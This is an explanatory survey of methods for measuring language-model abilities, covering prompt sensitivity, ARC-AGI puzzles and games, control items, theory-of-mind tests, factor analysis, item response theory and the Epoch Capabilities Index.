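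In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68 questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 percentage points and o3-mini lost 16, while Llama 3.3, which does not reason at length before answering, lost 38.

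A doctor who works out the diagnosis before reading the options would notice that it is missing from the list. The drops in score suggest that some models instead relied heavily on the list and picked the most plausible option. But the altered questions also require more confidence, because medical exams usually ask for the best answer, and with that answer gone, the model has to reject a second-best answer that may be quite reasonable. Only doctors' scores on both versions could show how much of the drop comes from this added difficulty.

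### One score or a range

Changing the instructions around exam questions can change a model's score even when the questions stay the same, as happened with GPT-4 on the bar exam. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that formatting changes alone, such as different separators, could shift one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats on the eight models that had shown a significant difference between old and new problems. For five of the models, the difference was no longer significant in any of the four formats, so a result about reasoning can depend on the choice of prompt. Llama3-8B got much worse on both sets of problems under two of the formats and often left the answer blank.

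No single answer format is the most reliable for every model. Asking for a short program instead of written steps removed the effect of large numbers in that study, but *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that method the least robust on GSM-Symbolic. If a model misreads a problem, its program will calculate the wrong thing even when the code runs correctly.

An invented example shows what a single score can hide. Two models answer the same questions under five equally reasonable wordings.

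| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 81% | 79% | 82% | 78% | 80% | 78–82% |
| B | 91% | 84% | 76% | 70% | 64% | 77% | 64–91% |

B would be 11 points ahead in a report based on wording 1 and 14 points behind in one based on wording 5. The best score is a better guide to what B can do with a well-chosen prompt, but users who write their own prompts should expect something closer to the average. The range of scores usually widens as testers try more wordings, so they should state how many they tried.

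### Reading a drop in the score

A lower score is evidence of a missing ability if the altered question still has one right answer, people who can solve the original can also solve the new version, and the drop is too large to be chance. The evidence is stronger if the model understands the new conditions, as GPT-4 mostly did with number bases, and if harmless changes of the same length have no effect. The question about Liam still has one right answer, and few adults would probably make the same mistake of applying a discount. The drop on GSM-Symbolic's new numbers is much less convincing because the arithmetic was harder and, for most models, the difference could have been chance.

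Even a genuine drop in score seldom shows that a model lacks an ability. GPT-4 got 38.6% of base-9 sums right, far more than guessing would produce, and it improved when given examples. This suggests that it could add, but less reliably in unfamiliar conditions.

A stable score also doesn't prove that a model understands the questions. A program could multiply all the numbers in a question, and multiply by seven if the word "week" appears. It would solve the question about Maria with any name and any numbers, without understanding what a tray is. It would get the version with the clause about five smaller rolls wrong, but its programmer could add a rule for that too. A model can also answer every rewording of a sensible question correctly but fail on a senseless one. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, the models failed most sharply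 on questions with impossible premises, which they should have declined to answer.

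## Benchmarks built to isolate one ability

A program that multiplies all the numbers in a word problem can get the right answer without understanding the problem. Some researchers try to rule out such shortcuts when they design a test, instead of rewording its questions afterwards. They define one ability and write items that require little else, especially little specialist knowledge. They include both easy and hard items, because a test that everyone passes or everyone fails can't distinguish between test takers. They also add control items, which resemble the others but would be answered wrongly by a test taker relying on a shortcut.

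### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that began with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the corpus and argued against judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. Developers can raise that skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data, so skill alone does not show how well a system copes with anything new. The paper therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This depends on how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how far those tasks differ from what it already knows. If two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent by this definition.

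A test based on this definition has to give everyone roughly the same starting point. ARC puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist. They involve no language or facts about the world.

### One puzzle in words

Each puzzle usually has two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gives an example with three-by-three grids, in which each input row contains one grey cell.

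| Row | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Top | black, black, gray | green, green, green |
| Middle | black, gray, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| Bottom | gray, black, black | red, red, red |

A row turns red if its gray cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. This pair alone would also fit a rule that only the top row turns green. Another pair rules that out, because all three of its gray cells are on the right and all three rows turn green. If the gray cells in the new grid are on the right, left and middle, from top to bottom, the rows turn green, red and yellow.

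People see the grids as pictures, but language models usually get them as digits. The input above becomes 005, 050, 500 and the output 333, 444, 222. This hardly matters in a grid this small, but in a 30-by-30 grid, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 places apart in the text, so a shape that a person sees at a glance can be hard for a model to find.

### Three versions

| Version | Task | Human results | Early AI score | Later AI score |
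|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles, mostly with one rule | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 20% (2020) | 88% (2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Grid puzzles with several interacting rules | At least two people solved every puzzle | 3% (2025) | 91.25% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | At least two people solved every game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the set-up (December 2026) |

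The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, relied on brute-force search, which combines simple operations, such as rotating or recolouring, in many ways until one combination fits the examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the contest's entrants together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by this method. Nearly half of the first version could therefore be solved by a method that has little to do with learning efficiently.

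Language models did badly on these puzzles until they began to reason at length before answering. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet called the result a surprising advance but noted that OpenAI had trained the model on the public training puzzles (quoted in Willison, 2024).

For the second version, the designers chose puzzles that are harder to solve by search. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize several coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. The team tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public. People solved 75% of the puzzles they attempted, averaged by puzzle, and took 2.7 minutes on average. In May 2025, OpenAI's publicly released version of o3 scored 3%, and the best entry in that year's contest reached 24% at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle.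 *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Yi-Chia Chen had won the contest with 91.25% and that three other teams had also passed 85%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, describes the third version, a set of 135 games made by the foundation's own game studio. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a few possible actions but isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers banned numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games were different enough from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. As a control, the designers used programs that pressed buttons at random. These were not supposed to solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy first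 levels that teach the player how the game works.

The score for each level is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions the median person needed, counting only people who finished the level, and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person gets 25%. The maximum is 115%, later levels count for more, and testers stop a model once it has used five times the median number of actions. This is the closest the series has come to measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense, because each action is a piece of experience with the game.

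### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.50%. A model would score about 5% by finishing only the first level of a six-level game as efficiently as the median person. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported on the foundation's study of 160 runs by two newer models, which also scored below 1%. The foundation attributed the low scores to three recurring reasoning errors.

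OpenAI found another cause two months later and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness, the software that passes information between a model and the test, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 frames fit within that limit. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

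The foundation had argued at launch that the format was not limiting models' performance. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a specially written harness and 0% without it, which showed that the model could read the frames. But a model that can read every frame may still fail to retain what it learned from earlier ones. OpenAI's settings were not written for these games, so their effect is hard to attribute to game-specific help. However, the settings don't explain all the early failures, since OpenAI tested a newer model than those in the launch results.

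Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them along with the cost. The foundation now publishes results from two harnesses. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other also keeps its reasoning.

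*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives both results for a single model on the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, for about $26,000 (roughly $475 per game), and 99.9% with the other, for about $19,000 (roughly $340 per game). Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. With the standard harness, Astra's run at the highest reasoning setting cost about half as much as its run with no reasoning and scored 27 points higher.

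Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

A typical person would score lower than the 100% that charts of these scores often show for people. The foundation gave each game to about ten people and kept it if at least two finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games, which were meant to be easier than the private ones.

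GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was therefore much closer to an ordinary player's score than to the human line on the chart. ARC Prize's September report gives a more informative comparison. With preserved reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

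### Whether the puzzles measure the ability

Some critics reject the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Others accept the definition but doubt the test. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ARC puzzles are unusual in having one correct answer, which follows from the simplest rule. The tiny puzzle with the gray cells shows why simplicity matters. Another program also fits all of its examples by dividing wider grids into three regions and colouring each row according to the region that contains the odd cell, though nothing in the examples suggests this rule. Outside puzzles, people often have to choose between several defensible answers.

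*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The 2026 contest provides some evidence for this. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, far better than o3 had done a year earlier, even though such a small model is unlikely to be a general problem solver.

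Training on the test task can produce the same effect in large models. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer can do this without seeing any private puzzles. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the answers with a program and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that kind are unfamiliar to it. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC uses. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that contributed to its score.

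The designers responded by making the private games of the third version harder than the public ones and unlike them. They also disregard scores on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing models scored about 99% on those games when they wrote each game's rules as a program and tested the program against what happened. The foundation has released a program that gets 100% on the same games by replaying human moves, so a high public score alone doesn't show whether a model worked out the rules or copied a solution. The private results of late 2026 are much stronger evidence, though the models may still have practised on invented games of the same general type.

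### Five checks on the same rule

A person who has understood the rule about gray cells can do more than colour in one new grid. Beger and colleagues used this to build control items for the first version of ARC. For each of 400 public puzzles, the model had to pass five checks:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair;
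- repair a faulty pair;
- work back from an output to a possible input.

The faulty pairs included wrong answers that people had given to the same puzzles.

The three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84% to 89% of the ordinary answers right. But the five models in the study passed every check on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five checks. If failures on the checks were unrelated, a model that passed each one 90% of the time would pass all five on only 59% of puzzles. But models also contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs, which is harder to excuse. GPT-5.4 passed all five checks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but passed them in both runs on only 146.

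On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all the checks only 1% to 8% of the time. The new puzzles were probably harder than the old ones, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the difference. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning. No formal human group took the five checks, and people might fail some of them too, particularly writing a program. The study is good evidence that a model can produce a correct grid with an incomplete or unstable grasp of the rule, but it does not show how much better people would do.

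### False-belief stories

Control items have mattered even more in tests of social reasoning. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute thoughts and beliefs to others, which most children develop between the ages of three and five. Psychologists test it in children with stories about someone who believes something false. In 2023, the Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 a story about Sam, who finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3 completed one sentence with what Sam would see when she opened the bag, popcorn, and another with what she believed was in it, chocolate. Heaven reports that Kosinski concluded theory of mind might have emerged in the model as a by-product of its training.

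The question about what Sam sees is a control, because a program that always answered "chocolate" would fail it. It would not detect a program that gives the word on the label whenever a question contains "believes". The psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to the story that would expose such a program.

| Version | Does Sam have reason to believe the bag holds chocolate? | Answer by the label rule |
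|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Chocolate (right) |
| The bag is transparent | No, she can see popcorn | Chocolate (wrong) |
| Sam cannot read | No, the label means nothing to her | Chocolate (wrong) |

The label rule looks like perfect social understanding on the original story alone, but it scores one in three on an equal mix of the three versions. GPT-3 failed when the changes required a few extra steps of reasoning, so Kosinski's result was weak evidence for the ability he had claimed. But extra steps, such as realising that a transparent bag shows its contents, also make the story harder, and without human answers nobody could tell by how much.

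*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared several models with 1,907 people on a battery of tests. It included new items to reduce the risk that models had already seen the test items in training. People and models were nearly perfect on false-belief stories. On stories about a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a key fact, GPT-4 did worse than people and Llama 2 did better.

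Further controls reversed that impression. GPT-4 tended not to commit to an answer on whether the speaker knew the fact, but it did well when the researchers asked which was more likely. Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker did not know, which is correct in every faux pas story, and it lost its advantage when the researchers added versions in which the speaker probably did know. The original scores had therefore understated GPT-4's ability and overstated Llama 2's. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are more useful for designing such tests than for judging what models can do today.

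### The dispute over analogies

Taylor Webb and his colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested GPT-3 on analogies. To give it problems it could not have seen, they created puzzles in the form of Raven's matrices, the picture puzzles common in IQ tests, but encoded shape, colour and position as numbers. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of the study of five checks, praised the work but told Heaven that solving number matrices is not the same as solving Raven's problems, because the encoding removes the visual part. The text format probably made this test easier for the model, though it may make large ARC grids harder.

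Martha Lewis and Mitchell then tested another of Webb's tasks, analogies between strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet and told the test taker the new order. If the new alphabet began x, m, b, q, t, for example, then x m b q should change to x m b t. People still did well, but GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' analogies depended on familiar material.

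Webb and his co-authors replied that the new problems also require counting through an unfamiliar list, which language models of that time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved many of the shuffled problems. This is a good reply to the claim that the model had no general grasp of the analogy, because the model had to know what to count before it could write the program. But people managed without code. That difference counts against the model only if keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of making analogies, which neither side's data can settle.

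### What low and high scores support

In April 2026 the foundation presented the gap between people and models on its games as proof that artificial general intelligence did not yet exist. In September, after Astra had closed the gap, the foundation said that closing it did not amount to general intelligence. The two positions are consistent if efficient learning of new games is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. However, the April argument also depended on the scores reflecting what the models could learn, and the harness had made that doubtful.

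A low score on an ability test supports the claim that a model could not do those items under those conditions. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, testers also need to show that it could read the format, remember what it had seen and take any extra steps unrelated to the ability. They should also give people the same test under conditions as similar as possible.

A high score on private items, with controls for the obvious shortcuts, is better evidence than an exam result that a model can learn something new. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can discover the rules of unfamiliar games and use them efficiently when it can keep its reasoning. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize emphasises, and a new employee often has neither. The foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas, which is much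 harder to define and score than filling in a grid.

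## Abilities inferred from many benchmark scores

ARC-AGI's designers began with an ability and built a test for it, but other researchers start from existing scores. They collect many models' results on many benchmarks, find which results rise and fall together, and infer a few abilities that could explain the pattern. Psychologists have studied human intelligence this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this.

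### Factor analysis of a small table

Here are invented scores for six models on four benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Algebra | Word problems | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 20% | 24% | 30% | 32% |
| B | 1 billion | 28% | 32% | 22% | 24% |
| C | 10 billion | 46% | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| D | 10 billion | 54% | 58% | 48% | 50% |
| E | 100 billion | 72% | 76% | 82% | 84% |
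| F | 100 billion | 80% | 84% | 74% | 76% |

Any two columns of scores have a correlation of at least 0.93. Factor analysis accounts for such correlations with a hidden common cause, called a factor. If there is only one, a model's standardised score on benchmark i is

xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

where f is the model's level on the factor, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and eᵢ is everything peculiar to that benchmark, including chance. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 produce a correlation of 0.72. A computer works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. The average squared loading is the share of the variance in scores that the factor explains.

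Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance. In this table, one such sum captures 97%, but this is not necessarily strong evidence of general intelligence, because the scores follow a simple rule. Each tenfold increase in size adds 26 points to every score, and when two models are the same size, the one that scores 8 points higher in mathematics scores 8 points lower in history and law.

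Larger models might do better because they have a general ability that smaller ones lack, or because they have separately learned more algebra and more law. The correlations between benchmark scores would be the same in both cases. A developer can also raise scores on every benchmark at once by adding training text on every subject or more practice with multiple-choice questions. If two benchmarks share questions or sources, their scores will agree partly because of that overlap.

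*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical fact that scores rise together from the theory that a single ability causes this. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson, for example, accepted the fact for people but rejected the theory. He thought mental tests correlate because each draws on many small processes, some of which it shares with other tests.

### Three factors or one

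*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. It found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (here, predicting the next word of ordinary text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, a pattern that a single general ability would not explain.

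The sample had only 29 language models, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A second analysis, with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, produced nearly the same factors, but it used the same language models. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had reasoning scores of 3.6 and 3.1. No other language model scored above about 1.0.

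In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591 with scores on 12 tests. They expected to find four abilities familiar from research on people, but a statistical model with those four abilities produced negative variances, which are impossible. A statistical model with one general factor worked much better. This factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for the general factor in people. The tests of knowledge and reading also shared a smaller factor.

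This high figure partly reflects the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and three of those drew on the same set of elementary mathematics questions. Scores on the ethics and health tests correlated at 0.98, so the two hardly count as separate measures. Model size explained only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. Ilić and Gignac had no data on another possible cause, the amount of text each model was trained on. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has been taught.

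The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Ilić and Gignac could not have found a language-modelling factor because none of their tests measured next-word prediction. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, and comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so a weaker general factor could underlie them. Ilić and Gignac built a general factor into their final model after simpler models had failed.

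Studies with newer models mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. This difference is small, so it is only weak evidence that the categories measure distinct abilities (discriminant validity).

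Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variance in the raw scores and 77% after he subtracted the average improvement over time. A smaller general factor therefore remains, at least among these models, the latest of which date from around the beginning of 2025.

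Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a second component, the largest after the general factor. This "Claudiness" combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. It may reflect one company's training choices more than how abilities are organised in language models generally.

### Item response theory

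Factor analysis is usually applied to whole-test scores, whereas item response theory deals with single questions. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which Li and colleagues used to estimate how hard exam questions are for models. A common extension adds a third quantity to ability and difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a is discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates test takers just below its difficulty from those just above. Take a model with θ = 1 and questions with a = 1.5. On an easy question with b = 0,

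P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

and on a hard one with b = 2,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)) ≈ 0.18

If the questions discriminated less well, with a = 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, and the answers would provide less information about the model's ability.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing, so *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets the minimum probability of a correct answer at 1/k for a question with k options. With four options, the probability of a correct answer on the hard question rises from 0.18 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18, or about 0.39.

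A computer estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. It searches for the values that would make those answers most likely. A question counts as hard if models that do well on other questions get it wrong, even if its author meant it to be easy.

### Shorter tests

The formula also shows which questions are worth asking. The information in an answer, which a discussion of *A benchmark is a sensor* defines as the inverse of the squared standard error, is

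I = a²P(1 − P)

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when P, the model's probability of answering correctly, is one half, because the result is then hardest to predict. The table shows how many questions a tester needs to estimate the ability of the model with θ = 1 to within a standard error of 0.3, if each question has a discrimination (a) of 1.5.

| Difficulty of the questions | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
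|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (matched to the model) | 50% | 0.56 | 20 |
| 2 (too hard) | 18% | 0.34 | 33 |
| −2 (far too easy) | 99% | 0.02 | about 450 |

An adaptive test uses this to reduce the number of questions needed. It starts with a question of medium difficulty, estimates the model's ability from the answer, picks the question most informative at that estimate, and repeats these steps until the standard error is small enough. With this approach, researchers have predicted models' scores on 112 other benchmark tasks from 16 questions, with an average error below 7%.

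Such a test depends on accurate difficulty estimates, which testers have to make from earlier models' results. If a question has since leaked, it may be much easier for a new model than its estimated difficulty implies. One leaked question can noticeably shift the result of a 16-question test, though it hardly matters in a long one. Good predictions from a few questions also don't prove that the questions measure a particular ability, since one would expect such predictions if most benchmarks mainly reflect the same general factor.

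### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory can also compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced single questions with whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and a score on either can then be placed on a common scale.

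The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this method. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
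|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that scores 59% on WeirdML and another that scores 72% on ARC-AGI would therefore both be placed at about 150 from those scores alone, even if they had no test in common. However, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment, since scores near either end are weak evidence of capability.

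The single scale fits the data fairly well, explaining 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than expected on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field.

Ho and colleagues also admit that the index depends on somewhat arbitrary choices. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any questions. The newest benchmarks may also seem harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar scale to track the price of AI services, handles sparse data by first fitting ten benchmarks with scores from many models, then holding their values fixed while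 adding the others.

Such a scale adds little to the ranking when every model has taken the same tests. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts Epoch AI's method to agents working on computer science research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Ranking the agents by the share of tasks they passed gives almost the same order. The index is more useful for comparing models across several years, when few of them have taken the same benchmarks.

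A given number of points is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The index covers more kinds of test, but a gain of ten points doesn't correspond to anything observable outside the benchmarks.

It is also hard to tell from the scale when the pace of progress has changed. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of improvement with moderate noise, their method detected it within two or three months. But in simulations without a speed-up, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

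### Adding model size to the factors

None of these methods separates a model's ability from its size. Ryan Kearns tries to do so in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* with what he calls the structured capabilities model. It combines factor analysis with scaling laws, which predict performance from size or computation, and has two steps:

f = w · log n + u

x = Lf + e

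Here n is the number of parameters and f is a list of abilities. The weights w measure how much each ability grows with size, and u is the part of each ability that size does not explain. The loadings L measure how strongly each score in x depends on each ability, and e is measurement error specific to each test, such as trouble with an unusual answer format. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow as models grow.

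Kearns used 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis found one general factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared, and this factor rose with model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

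Kearns's own results make that conclusion doubtful. Transforming the scores without adding size to the analysis also split the general factor, into shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split comes from the transformation. When he removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the tendency for scores to rise together but leaves much of it unexplained.

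Kearns also tested the model's predictions. He left out one of the 19 tests and estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of language models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the missing test, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. This resembles the practical problem of predicting how stronger models will do.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
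|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Observational scaling laws, the main alternative, use principal components as ability estimates. Principal components don't separate out error specific to one test, so they can count a quirk of that test as part of an ability. The structured model had a smaller error on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single test about the sequence of events in a person's day. Both methods clearly did better than model size alone, so the scores contain useful information that a parameter count does not.

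Kearns compared the structured model with ordinary factor models only on how well they fitted the existing data. Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the fit slightly worse on the others. He did not compare the models' predictions, so it is still unknown whether including size helps a factor model predict new tests. The method is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because their developers generally don't publish parameter counts.

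### When the models or the tests change

The main objection to all these methods is that the abilities they find depend on which models and tests the researcher includes. In the invented table, a researcher who looked only at models with 100 billion parameters would find a trade-off between mathematics and the other two subjects, but no general factor. If removing a few small models makes an ability disappear, it is probably not a property of the models that remain. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the results of any factor analysis also depend on its tasks.

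Psychologists who study people can at least sample from a population that changes slowly, but language models have no comparable population. Companies release the versions that did well in their own tests, volunteers upload hundreds of slight variants of the same open model, and the best models of one year are obsolete the next.

Krakauer's most striking result seems to support the objection, but it depends on a later group of only four models. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length arrived. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised. With so few models in the later group, however, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, and one unusual model can change the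 result completely. The later models also scored close to the maximum on some benchmarks, which weakens correlations even if their abilities have not diverged.

Some results have held up when the data changed. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models and got very similar results, although all of these models came from the same leaderboard and took the same tests. *Messier* (2026) provides a stronger check. It fits a Rasch model to a different collection of tests, designed for AI agents, and its ranking broadly matches Epoch AI's index in an overall comparison of 74 models. Two rankings agree most easily when they include both very weak and very strong models, so agreement among the top ten would be stronger evidence.

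A capability score can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to a real ability. Ho and colleagues found that their scores explained 85% of the variance in models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale, while the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Someone who wants a rough forecast of how a model will do on similar tasks can use the score without deciding what causes it. But time horizons come largely from software tasks that resemble some of the benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence about work such as advising a client.

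*The Price of Intelligence* fixes some benchmarks as anchors, which keeps its ability estimates from drifting as new tests are added. Anchoring does not guarantee measurement invariance, which would require the benchmarks to relate to ability in the same way for models from 2023 and 2026. A developer could break this invariance by training heavily on material like the anchor benchmarks.

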